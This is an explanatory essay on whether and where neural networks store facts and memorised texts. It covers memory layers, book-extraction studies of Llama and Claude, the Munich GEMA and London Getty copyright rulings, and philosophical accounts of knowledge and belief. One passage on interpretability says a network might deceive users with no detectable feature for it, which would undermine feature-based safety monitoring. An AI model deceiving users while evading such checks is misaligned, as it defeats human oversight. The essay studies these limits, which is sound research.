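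Another approach gives the network a separate memory. In *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024), Vincent-Pierre Berges and colleagues at Meta replaced some feed-forward parts with tables of up to 128 billion weights. The network compares each input with a large set of keys and uses only the values stored with the few best matches. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues used such a table to teach a model new facts. They updated only the entries that the model used much more for the new facts than for ordinary text. The model's score on an older set of questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% when they retrained all the weights.

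DeepSeek's Engram, which Xin Cheng and colleagues presented in January 2026 in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, comes closest to giving a fact a literal address. A formula fixed in the program turns the last two or three tokens into row numbers in a large table, and the network uses the vectors in those rows. With the table switched off, the model kept 29 to 44% of its scores on tests of factual knowledge but 81 to 93% on reading comprehension, where the text supplies the answers.

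These systems show that learned facts don't have to be spread throughout a neural network. Their facts have known locations because someone added a mask, a table or a fixed formula to assign them. Ordinary training includes none of these. Its loss depends only on the network's outputs, so it doesn't favour a tidy arrangement of the weights over a tangled one that gives the same outputs. Some order may still arise as a by-product, as Meng and colleagues' results for middle-layer feed-forward parts suggest, but nothing guarantees that each fact will have its own place.

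Even when designers choose where information is stored, the location rarely corresponds to a single fact. A mask confines biology as a whole to a block of weights, which has no separate entry for what mitochondria do. Engram assigns its rows to short phrases, and unrelated phrases can share a row because there are far more phrases than rows. The row for "Alexander the Great" supplies a vector that the rest of the network was trained to use, and without that network, no one could work out from the vector who his father was.

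## Whether a memorised text is stored in the weights

Word-for-word recall is the strongest case for saying that weights literally store something, because reciting a novel requires its exact wording, while a model can name Alexander's father in many different sentences. Since 2025, courts have had to decide whether a model that can recite a text contains a copy of it.

### Measuring what a model can recite

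Researchers speak of extraction when they get a model to output a passage from its training data. They usually split the passage in two, give the model the first part (the prefix) and check whether it continues with exactly the second (the suffix). A single attempt can mislead, because the program that runs the model normally picks tokens partly at random. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore calculated the probability of the exact suffix. For a passage $z$ with a prefix of $a$ tokens and a suffix of $j$ tokens, it is

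$$p_z = \prod_{t=a+1}^{a+j} \Pr(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1})$$

Cooper and colleagues used 50 tokens each for the prefix and the suffix. Even if the model gives every token in the suffix a probability of 90%, the whole suffix has a probability of only 0.5%. They counted a suffix as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. Such a suffix has a code length of at most about 10 bits under the model.

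They tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers had used for training. They repeated the test every 10 characters through each book and calculated the share of the book that lay inside at least one extractable suffix. The table shows this share for two books at three stricter thresholds. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta over its Llama models.

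| Model | Book | $p_z$ at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
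| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

All three models had trained on both books, so being in the training data isn't enough for a text to be memorised. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of *Harry Potter* and George Orwell's *1984*, but only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3. It also yielded 49% of *The Alchemist*, while models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba yielded 4% and 6%. Larger models usually memorised more than smaller ones, and newer Llama models more than older ones. Popular books tended to be memorised most, probably because they are often quoted online.

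Large language models train on far more text than they could memorise. Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of 3.6 bits per weight in small networks. At that rate, the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 could hold about 250 billion bits. Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens, which leaves less than 0.02 bits per token.

A model might also guess a suffix because it writes good English. To rule this out, Cooper and colleagues ran the test on books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training. In one of these books, no suffix reached a probability of one in a quadrillion, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations. They also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model that hadn't trained on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. It could complete only a few passages, including quotations from the King James Bible and a speech by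 Barack Obama, which it had very likely seen elsewhere. A successful extraction is therefore good evidence that a text is in the weights, but it doesn't show which source the text came from.

### From fragments to a whole book

The test with 50-token passages doesn't show that anyone could recover a book this way, since they would need half of it for prompts. Longer prefixes make this problem worse. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes, but someone who can supply the 800 tokens before every passage already has the book. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites an argument by Lukas and colleagues that cues in the prompt can inflate estimates of memorisation. Cues alone can't explain the result for *Beloved*, since equally long prefixes extracted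 nothing distinctive from the book published after training, but they make it a weaker result than recovering a text with almost no prompt.

Cooper and colleagues got Llama 3.1 70B to produce a nearly exact copy of a 304-page *Harry Potter* book. They gave the model the start of the first line, "Mr. and Mrs. D", and used beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once and keeps the most probable. Their program added 50 tokens at a time and fed the output back to the model, dropping the oldest tokens once there were 3,000. The model tended to stop at the ends of chapters, so the program then inserted the next heading, such as "CHAPTER TWO". The copy had a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences were in formatting, though the model occasionally skipped a line. Cooper and colleagues call this an extreme case that doesn't represent most of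 the books they tested.

*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* almost word for word from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The study covered only 14 books and four commercial models, and in many runs the output began correctly but then departed from the book.

Exact matching also misses some memorised text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) counts continuations that differ from the original by a few small edits. For one passage, the measured probability of the exact wording was zero, but the near matches had a combined probability of 86%. A model's ordinary behaviour also doesn't reveal everything it could recite. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that further training can bring out verbatim recall of books.

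### Where else the text could be

Cooper and colleagues quote an earlier paper in which Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann argue that an extracted text must be in the model's parameters because "there is nowhere else it could be". This is easy to check in the *Harry Potter* experiment, where the text could have come from the prompt, the program or the weights. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so each token can carry at most 17 bits, and the six-token prompt can carry about 100. The program was about 100 lines of standard code containing none of the story, and the chapter headings added very little. A 304-page novel takes hundreds of thousands of bits even with good compression, so nearly all of it must have come from the weights.

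When a text comes out only once in many attempts, some of the information comes from the person who picks it out. Someone who compares 1,000 outputs with the book and picks the matching one supplies about 10 bits. That is little compared with the information in 50 tokens of prose, but with billions of attempts, a researcher could get short passages out of a model that had never seen them.

### Producing a text and containing a copy

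One can accept all this and still deny that the model contains a copy. A pianist who can play a sonata by heart must have the notes in her memory, but nobody calls her a copy of the score. Perhaps the model produces the text anew each time from what it has learned about language, just as a model that can multiply can work out 2<sup>100</sup> without having memorised it.

The sentences of a novel don't follow from the rules of English the way a product follows from the rules of arithmetic, as the tests on unseen books confirm. The ability to produce a text means little if the user has to specify it in full. A program that printed every possible sequence of letters would eventually print *Harry Potter*, but telling it which sequence to stop at would take as much information as the book itself, whereas Llama needed only the first few words.

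A compressed file is a closer comparison. To make a ZIP file, a program replaces repeated phrases with references to earlier ones and gives common symbols short codes. The result is unreadable without a suitable program, but people would still call a ZIP file of a novel a copy of the novel. So needing a program to recover a text from weights is no reason to deny that they contain a copy, provided that the program doesn't supply the text itself.

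Weights differ from a ZIP file in other ways. People make a ZIP file to keep its contents, whereas training adjusts weights to predict text in general. A user can usually delete one document from a ZIP file without harming the rest, but a model uses the same weights for thousands of books and every other task. Nobody has shown which weights hold *Harry Potter*, and researchers have not found a separate place for each fact. These are differences in purpose and arrangement, and a person could still get the book from either.

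How much of the text the reader must already have to recover more of it matters more. For *Harry Potter*, Llama 3.1 70B works much like a compressed file with a short title. For much of *Beloved*, it can continue a passage the reader already has, so it is at best a copy of fragments. Hardly any of *Sandman Slim* can be recovered. The same weights can therefore contain a copy of one book and not of another.

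### Song lyrics in Munich

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and composers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". The Munich Regional Court (LG München I) decided the case on 11 November 2025. According to its judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), both sides agreed that the lyrics had been in the training data of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GEMA's lawyers had asked the chatbot simple questions such as "What are the lyrics of" followed by the title. The chatbot answered with altered versions of the lyrics, without searching the web.

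OpenAI argued that its models don't store particular training texts. It said their parameters reflect relationships between words across the whole dataset, and that probabilities for a sequence of words arise only when a model processes a user's input. It added that GEMA had provoked the outputs by trying prompts repeatedly and by setting up some versions of the chatbot as experts on song lyrics. It also said that nearly all the outputs were hallucinations rather than recitations.

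GEMA replied that the weights are fixed after training, so the same input always gives the same probabilities. The variation comes from the program that picks tokens at random, which GEMA regarded as separate from the model. On this view, the altered lyrics were not evidence that the model had stored the originals imperfectly.

German copyright law gives authors control over reproduction. LG München I required that a reproduction be physically fixed and that it be possible to make the work perceptible, even if only indirectly. The court found that the lyrics in the model met both requirements. It inferred memorisation by comparing the original lyrics with the model's answers to simple prompts. According to PwC's *LG München*, a summary of the ruling, the court ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex. GEMA didn't have to identify a separate record of each song. The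 court held that a work broken down into parameters is still physically fixed, and that an exception for text and data mining doesn't cover the copies that training leaves in the model.

This reasoning treats the model like a compressed file and the chatbot as the program that reads it. It is persuasive that the lyrics were stored, but the errors in them leave it unclear how complete the copies were. Measurements like those of Cooper and colleagues could help answer this. If the model assigns each correct word a high probability, random selection probably caused the errors, as GEMA said, but if it assigns a wrong word a much higher probability than the correct one, the error is in the weights.

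In *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, Wyczik objects that the court stretched the meaning of "reproduction" far beyond its intended scope by including incidental memorisation. Whether developers intended to memorise the lyrics may well matter for what the law should allow, but it doesn't affect whether anyone can get the lyrics back out. OpenAI appealed, and in April 2026 Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* reported the company's position that the court misunderstood how the models work, because they store no copies that someone could simply call up.

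On 31 July 2026 the same court ruled for GEMA again, this time against Suno, an American company whose model generates music. LG München I (2026) ordered Suno to stop copying five songs and the chorus of a sixth, including for training in the United States. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), an article in a journalists' union newsletter, reports that the court again found reproduction in the model itself. The court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which save space by discarding detail. A JPEG can be a copy of a photograph without matching every pixel, so a model could contain a song despite small errors. It is unclear how much detail a file can lose before it holds only the general style of the original, and a model may be well past that point for most of its training data.

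### Photographs in London

On 4 November 2025, a week before the first Munich ruling, the English High Court reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Getty Images, a photograph agency, had sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a model that turns text into images. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith explains in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) that Getty dropped much of its case near the end of the trial. It accepted that it had no evidence of training in the United Kingdom, and it gave up its copyright claim about the model's outputs after Stability blocked the relevant prompts.

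The remaining copyright claim was about importing the finished model. English law forbids importing or distributing an "infringing copy" of a work in certain circumstances, and Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was one because making its weights would have infringed copyright if Stability had done it in the United Kingdom. Getty argued that the copying during training was enough, and did not claim that the model was a copy of its photographs or stored any of them.

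The judge disagreed. Mondaq's *U.K. High Court Issues First Major Ruling On Generative AI And IP* summarises her test as requiring that an infringing copy must at some time have consisted of, contained or stored a copy of the work. She found that the weights never had. The law firm Wiggin (2025) quotes her describing the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt" and calling Getty's central submission "entirely misconceived".

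She gave Getty permission to appeal on this point in December 2025. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that the case was going to the Court of Appeal in 2026. Legal 500's *The Gruffalo Goes To Court*, dated 23 November 2026, still refers to the appeal as current.

### How far the courts disagree

Much of the difference between the rulings comes from the evidence. The Munich court could compare the model's outputs with nine texts known to be in its training data. In London, Getty conceded the point that GEMA contested, so the judge didn't have to decide whether the model had memorised particular photographs. The models and works also differed. Popular lyrics appear on many websites, and repetition makes memorisation more likely, while a photograph may appear only a few times in an image model's training data. GPT-4 could contain the words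 of "Männer" while Stable Diffusion contains none of Getty's photographs, just as Llama 3.1 70B contains *Harry Potter* and almost nothing of *Sandman Slim*.

The legal questions also differed. GEMA claimed that the models reproduced the lyrics in Germany. Getty's claim depended on how English law defines an infringing import, and on whether a model can be an infringing copy without having stored a copy of the work. A model that does store a work could in principle meet the English test, so the ruling doesn't settle what would happen if someone proved that Stable Diffusion had memorised a photograph.

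The English judge and the Munich court still disagree about the word "copy". The English judge contrasts storing a work with learning patterns from it, and OpenAI relies on the same contrast. The Munich court holds that a work can be stored in learned parameters, and it has the better argument. As Cooper and colleagues observe, what a model learns from its training data is sometimes highly specific. If a model gives each word of a song a probability near 100% once it has the preceding words, the statistical pattern it has learned is the song itself. So even if weights contain only patterns, they may still contain copies. But the English judge's description may be right for the great majority of training data, which no one can recover from the model.

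American law defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, directly or with a machine. Weights from which a memorised text can be extracted seem to fit that definition, although Cooper and colleagues note that American courts have so far been unreceptive to the argument that models are derivative works. They also stress that even if a model is a copy, "fair use", an exception to American copyright, may permit it. If fair use doesn't apply, each download of Llama 3.1 70B might count as distributing *Harry Potter*, and Cooper and colleagues consider a million downloads a conservative estimate. A court can order the destruction of pirated DVDs of one title without affecting other titles, but destroying the copy of *Harry Potter* in Llama would mean destroying the whole model.

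## Whether containing information amounts to knowledge

Nobody thinks a ZIP file of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* knows who Harry's parents were, although it contains the whole novel. So if Llama 3.1 70B also contains a copy, that alone doesn't show that the model knows who they were. The philosopher Anthony Kenny made the same point with a timetable, which contains information about when trains leave but doesn't know it. For Kenny, containing information is a state, while knowledge is an ability. For example, a traveller who knows the times can catch the 9:15, tell a friend that it has gone, and notice a misprint in the timetable.

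### Knowledge as an ability

Gilbert Ryle put abilities at the centre of his account of the mind in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He attacked the idea that acting intelligently means first consulting a rule and then applying it. Consulting a rule itself takes intelligence, since people can do it badly, for instance by choosing a rule that doesn't fit the case. If every intelligent act needed an intelligent consultation before it, that consultation would need another, and nobody could begin. So some knowledge must consist in being able to do things. A boy who has learned chess by watching may make only legal moves and object to illegal ones without being able to state the rules.

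Piccinini and Hetherington argue that knowing a fact is a skill, though it looks less like one than playing chess does. On their view, someone who knows that P knows how to represent the fact that P, how to ground this representation in the fact, and how to act on it when needed. They include storing traces of such representations among these skills, so treating knowledge as an ability doesn't rule out storage.

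A language model does better by this standard than a timetable. It can give the capital of France in answer to many different questions and use the fact when planning a trip. But the grounding requirement excludes some of what networks can recite, such as the birth date of the fictional character Anya Forger, because there is no fact for it to be grounded in.

The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker went further in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), arguing that it makes no sense to say that a brain stores knowledge. A notebook stores words, which its owner can look up and read, but nobody reads their own synapses. Retaining an ability is also different from storing an object somewhere. They added that knowledge belongs to the whole person, and that attributing it to the brain is like saying that a clock's spring tells the time.

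This is a good reason to be wary of inferring that, because a person knows French, French must be somewhere in her head, and to prefer "the model can answer" to "the weights know". But it doesn't show that all talk of storage is confused. A battery stores energy that nobody reads, and the number of bits that training saves in encoding a passage gives "storing information in weights" a definite meaning.

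Ludwig Wittgenstein questioned whether remembering needs a stored trace. In remarks 608 to 610 of *Zettel* (published in 1967), he imagines recognising a man he last saw years ago and recalling his name, and asks why this must have a cause in his nervous system. He also imagines plants whose seeds always grow into the parent's kind, although nothing in a seed corresponds to the plant that will come from it. Predicting the plant would require knowing where the seed came from. Wittgenstein writes that if remembering without a cause in the nervous system would upset our idea of causality, that idea is overdue for a challenge.

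Unlike these seeds, two identical files of weights give the same answers whatever their histories, provided they run on the same program with the same input and the same random choices. If one model can name the capital of France and another with the same architecture can't, their weights must differ. The ability therefore has a physical basis. Kenny allowed that abilities in general can have one. Whisky, for example, can make people drunk because it contains alcohol, and a chemist can weigh the alcohol but not the power to make people drunk.

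The basis of someone's knowledge need not have a separate part for each thing they know. A person who can lift 10, 20 and 30 kilograms doesn't have a separate set of muscles for each weight. A pocket calculator can add any two numbers of up to eight digits, which makes about ten thousand trillion sums, with one small circuit. No part of this circuit is only for 2 + 3 = 5, and damaging it would spoil an enormous number of sums at once. Another machine could look up sums in a table, so that deleting one row would remove one sum. It would have the same ability as the calculator for the sums in its table, but the basis of that ability would have a separate part for each sum.

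Unlike addition, dates of birth have no rule that covers every case, but a network can also hold many of them in the same weights. So Wittgenstein was wrong about traces in networks, but a trace doesn't need the same structure as what it allows someone to remember.

### A queen that comes out early

Daniel Dennett's essay *A Cure for the Common Code?*, reprinted in his book *Brainstorms* (1978), gives the best-known example of knowledge, or at least opinion, that isn't explicitly recorded. A designer of a chess program had complained to him that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. The rival program contained many explicit representations, but none meant anything like "get the queen out early".

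A chess program might score each position partly by how many squares its pieces can reach. A queen in the middle of an empty board can reach 27, more than any other piece, so moving the queen out tends to raise the score. The program counts these squares but computes nothing about when to move the queen. Its tendency to move the queen out is tacit, meaning that it shows only in how the whole program plays. The queen's position is explicit, because the program stores it in a separate state.

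Dennett was arguing against the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that thinking consists of operations on sentences in an inner code. Fodor answered in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that he had never claimed everything about a mind must be explicit, since the rules by which it works might be built in. But he held that if a thought causes another thought or an action, that thought must be explicitly represented. On this view, the program has a habit of bringing the queen out early but no thought about doing so.

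Dennett (1988), in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, replied that Fodor's theory commits him to inner states that have content and cause behaviour, but that such states might still be too unlike beliefs to justify ordinary talk of belief. He compared the theory to early genetics. Treating genes as discrete units led to many discoveries, which later showed that the units don't match the molecules very well.

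Where an engineer would have to look for the chess program's tendency matters more than whether it counts as a belief. An engineer who searched the program's memory for an instruction about the queen would find none. To remove the tendency, the engineer would have to change how the program scores positions, which would also change the rest of its play.

### Explicit for which process?

One difficulty with calling information explicit when it has "a state of its own" is that an encrypted file may have a separate line for every fact, yet a program without the key can't use any of them. David Kirsh's *When Is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990) proposes a different test, based more on how little time and computation a process needs to use the information than on whether an observer can point to it.

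The binary and base-three numerals for 14 both determine that the number is even, but only the binary numeral makes this explicit to a process that reads just the last digit. In binary, 14 is 1110, and the final 0 shows that it is even. Checking that digit takes one step however long the numeral is. In base three, 14 is 112, and the last digit isn't enough. A process has to add up all the digits and check whether the total is even, which takes longer for longer numerals.

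Kirsh's test is closely related to usable information, and it makes explicitness a matter of degree. If a direction in a network's activations marks whether a noun is plural, the next layer can use it in a single multiplication, so the information is explicit for that layer. A fact in the weights is not explicit for the last layer, which has no access to the weights of the layers below it and can use a fact they supply only after they have computed something from a particular input. The same fact is quite explicit for the surrounding program, which can query the whole network in one routine operation that takes a predictable amount of computation.

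In 2024, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, writing in a personal capacity, used Dennett's distinction to criticise what he called the strong feature hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a network does all its computation with features that each have their own direction and that a person could understand separately. A long enough catalogue of features would then describe everything the network does. Some AI safety plans depend on searching such a catalogue for dangerous features.

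His main counterexample was AlphaZero, which may prefer one move to another because a search many moves deep gave the first a better average result. One number may record the preference, but the reasons lie in the search as a whole, and no state represents them. He used the example to show that a system can act on something it never represents explicitly, though he didn't expect to find a search of this kind inside a language model. He also noted that pointing to a feature for Arabic leaves open how a network recognises Arabic, since something has to determine when to activate the feature.

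The criticism applies to arguments that a network lacks a tendency because no feature for it has been found. If a catalogue contains no feature for deceiving users, the network might still deceive them, just as Dennett's chess program brought out its queen without explicitly representing that goal. The criticism doesn't undermine the evidence for particular features, and its author accepted that networks represent many things explicitly, as Othello-GPT does with its board. He later wrote that he should have been more confident in the criticism, and that the field had since moved away from the strong hypothesis.

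### Sixteen propositions and one more

Tacit knowledge threatens the more familiar idea of belief. Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990) that if human memory works like a certain kind of neural network, beliefs do not exist.

Ramsey and colleagues began with how people ordinarily talk about belief. In one example, Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. In another, Inspector Clouseau hears that the butler spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, so he concludes that the butler is lying. We assume there is an answer to whether he inferred this from what he knew about the hotel, the train, or both. Ramsey and colleagues call this assumption "propositional modularity."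 It holds that beliefs are separate states with meanings, and that each can cause something on one occasion and have no effect on another.

They then trained a small network, Network A, to judge 16 statements about animals. Each statement was a row of 16 binary digits, the first eight for the animal and the last eight for what the statement said about it:

| Statement | Input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
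| Dogs have fur | 11000011 00001111 | 1 (true) |
| Cats have fur | 11001100 00001111 | 1 (true) |
| Fish have fins | 11110000 00001100 | 1 (true) |
| Cats have gills | 11001100 00000011 | 0 (false) |

The network had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, with 73 weights including the constants. Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which weren't in its training data.

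Network B had the same design and learned the same 16 statements plus "Fish have eggs". If the networks had been lists of sentences, B would have been A with one more line. Instead, the two differed in many places, and none of the differences corresponded to the extra statement. The argument runs as follows:

1. Common sense takes beliefs to be separate, meaningful states that can be active or idle.
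2. In Network A, each answer uses many weights and units at once, and each of these carries information about many statements.
3. Nothing in Network A can therefore be active or idle as one belief among others.
4. If human memory works like Network A, nothing in it is a belief.

Ramsey and colleagues defended only this conditional conclusion and took no position on whether memory works like this. They also had to explain why beliefs would turn out not to exist, rather than to be different from what people had thought. Copernicus changed what astronomers believed about the planets, but they still believed that planets existed. Lavoisier's chemistry, in contrast, implied that there was no phlogiston, the substance that burning things were supposed to release. Ramsey and colleagues thought beliefs would be like phlogiston, because nothing in such a network resembles a belief closely enough to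 count as one.

### Does common sense care about wiring?

Some critics deny that people assume anything about how minds are built when they talk about beliefs in ordinary life. The philosopher Radu Bogdan describes such talk as a social practice for gathering and sharing information about other people, not an early theory of the mind's design. Frances Egan, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, compares the argument to claiming there are no tables because they don't appear in quantum physics.

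Both are right that people could go on explaining one another's behaviour whatever neuroscientists found. But Clouseau's case still has some force. A court may have to decide whether an employer dismissed someone for being late or for joining a union, when the employer knew about both. In ordinary explanations of behaviour, we assume that a person can have a belief that played no part in what they did, though we don't obviously assume that every belief has its own piece of the brain.

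The step from shared weights to shared causes is the weakest part of the argument. Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel criticized it in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* (1994). As they understood the argument, if the units and connections that encode one representation are active, everything else encoded in them must be active too. They built a model as a counterexample.

The memory with two weights shows why the inference fails. Its weights were

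$$(2, 1) = 1.5\,(1, 1) + 0.5\,(1, -1)$$

For the input (1, 1), the first component contributes 3 and the second contributes 0. Both weights are used in the calculation, but the fact about (1, −1) doesn't affect the answer. For the input (1, 0), the components contribute 1.5 and 0.5, so both facts affect the answer. A fact can therefore affect the answer to one question and not another, as common sense requires, even though it has no weight of its own.

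Ramsey replied to Forster and Saidel that the parts of their model that acted separately weren't truly distributed. Someone could say the same about the two components here. But if a network counts as truly distributed only when no description separates the contributions of its facts, then Ramsey and colleagues hadn't shown that Network A was truly distributed, because they had observed only that every weight contributes to every answer.

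They conceded in 1990 that a hidden system of separate encodings might exist and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument, but they left it to their critics to show that this was likely. Later experiments on language models provide some evidence. ROME's edit about Pierre Curie changed one association and left most others unchanged, which is something like Henry forgetting where his keys are. This only partly supports the critics, because a successful edit doesn't show that the fact had its own location before the edit.

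Researchers looking for hidden encodings also have to rule out translations so flexible that they could be used to attribute beliefs even to a network that had learned nothing. Geiger and colleagues call this danger "an excess of representational claims".

### Standing beliefs and passing thoughts

Another reply to Ramsey and colleagues is to look for beliefs in what a network is disposed to do. Given "Dogs have fur", Network A's four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12 on Ramsey and colleagues' scale. One might call this pattern the belief that dogs have fur. Ramsey and colleagues object that most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, though these readers probably hadn't thought of it today before reading the example. A pattern of activations disappears with the next input, so it doesn't last long enough to be a belief.

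The disposition to produce the pattern does last, just as a sugar lump stays soluble while it is dry. Ramsey and colleagues reply that such dispositions aren't separate causes. When Network A reacts to one statement, they see no way to tell whether its dispositions towards two other statements played a part.

This reply depends on Network A having only a single layer of four units between statement and verdict, which leaves no intermediate conclusions in which another belief could appear. A large language model has dozens of layers and can also write out its reasoning. For *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They found that features for Texas were active between the prompt and the answer, "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California,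 the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" that operated at the same time.

So for this model, the question about Clouseau has an answer, which seems to be "both". The disposition to supply "Texas" is always in the weights, and on this occasion it produced an activation that affected the result. The study's tools replace parts of the model with an approximation, which leaves some doubt about the details. But the study still shows what it would mean for one standing belief among many to be active, without requiring each belief to have its own region of the weights.

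Ramsey and colleagues also used Network B to argue that networks that "believe" dogs have fur form a "chaotically disjunctive set", a list of cases with no shared property that the theory of networks could describe. That may be true of the networks' weights, but it is less plausible for their activations, now that vec2vec can translate between separately trained embedding models using only the shape of their spaces.

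Many philosophers would still want more than a disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006, revised 2023) reports that most philosophers of mind accept some version of representationalism, the view that believing P normally involves having a representation with the content P. Dispositionalists think the pattern of actual and possible behaviour is what matters. They imagine Rudolfo, an alien who becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan. It seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, even if nobody knows what is inside his head.

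The standard objections to dispositionalism also apply to language models. Someone who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry, so no single behaviour goes with the belief. A person in Moscow in 1937 might have believed that Stalin's purges were wrong and been careful never to show it. Similarly, after unlearning, a model may still retain facts that it no longer outputs.

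Dispositional accounts of belief handle partial knowledge well. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that people sometimes have only some of the dispositions that go with a belief, and that they then only sort of have the belief. That seems to fit a model that can give the location of the Space Needle in one sentence but fails when the same fact comes up the other way round. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that representations explain psychological findings that dispositions leave unexplained, and Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, deny that Schwitzgebel's account has the advantage he claims for it. For a network, the two approaches can be used together, because we can predict its answers from its dispositions, and experiments on its representations may explain why it has some of those dispositions and lacks others.

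### A log of a network's thoughts

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes looking for beliefs in networks directly, by interpreting AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes. These are attitudes, such as belief, desire or a degree of confidence, towards something that can be true or false. The long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes.

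Chalmers argues that lists of active concepts leave out what matters most. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even knowing the whole proposition isn't enough, because a system that represents an earthquake as having happened is very different from one that has an earthquake as its goal.

He places standing attitudes in the weights and active ones in the activations, which is close to the position that Ramsey and colleagues rejected. His project doesn't need to settle whether AI systems have minds, because he speaks of "generalized" attitudes. Even a thermostat can have these, since it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 as its goal. An entry in a thought log therefore wouldn't show that the system knows anything in Kenny's sense or Ryle's.

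Chalmers connects the project to the philosopher David Lewis's 1974 problem of how to work out what a man called Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean, given all the physical facts about him. Nobody has all the physical facts about a person, but researchers have every weight in a neural network and can record every activation. They can therefore attempt Lewis's version of the problem on a network, though they still lack a method for solving it.

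One difficulty for the project is its reliance on belief and desire, which Patricia and Paul Churchland have long argued are crude categories that a mature science may drop. Chalmers accepts that researchers may have to replace them with more precise ones. Tacit attitudes are harder to deal with. A log of explicit states would miss the tendency of Dennett's chess program to bring its queen out early. If the log also includes whatever the system is disposed to accept, it never ends, because a model that agrees that 1,001 is more than 1,000 will agree to countless similar statements. Restricting the log to relevant attitudes makes it finite, but someone has to decide which ones are relevant and could easily leave out a surprising tendency.

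Existing methods also have trouble separating belief in a statement from other properties of the sentence. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann took probes trained to tell true statements from false ones and tested them on negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of Italy". The probes often failed, so they can't have been detecting only whether the model took a statement to be true. In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues traced such failures to the use of a single direction in the model's activations. In the models they tested, one direction distinguished true from false statements in general, and another depended on whether the statement was negated. A probe that used both did much better, but identifying a direction for truth still falls far short of recording what a model believes, wants and supposes.

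### Ranking an answer without giving it

If knowledge is an ability, it might seem that a model can't know an answer it never gives. Zorik Gekhman and colleagues tested this in *Inside-Out* (2025). They defined knowledge of a question as the ability to rank its right answers above its wrong ones. Let $S(q, a)$ be a score for answer $a$ to question $q$. Then

$$K(q) = \text{the share of pairs } (a, \tilde a) \text{ for which } S(q, a) > S(q, \tilde a)$$

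where $a$ is a correct answer and $\tilde a$ an incorrect one. If a question has two correct answers (perhaps the same name spelled in two ways) and three incorrect ones, there are six pairs. A score that puts the right answer first in five of them gives $K = 0.83$, and random scores give about 0.5. Under a stricter definition, $K^*$, the model knows the answer only if every pair is in the right order.

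The result depends on where the score comes from. Gekhman and colleagues call a score external if it uses only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of the answer itself or the probability that the model outputs "true" when asked whether the answer is correct. An internal score comes from a linear probe trained on the model's activations to tell right answers from wrong ones. If the internal score gives a higher $K$ than every external one, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

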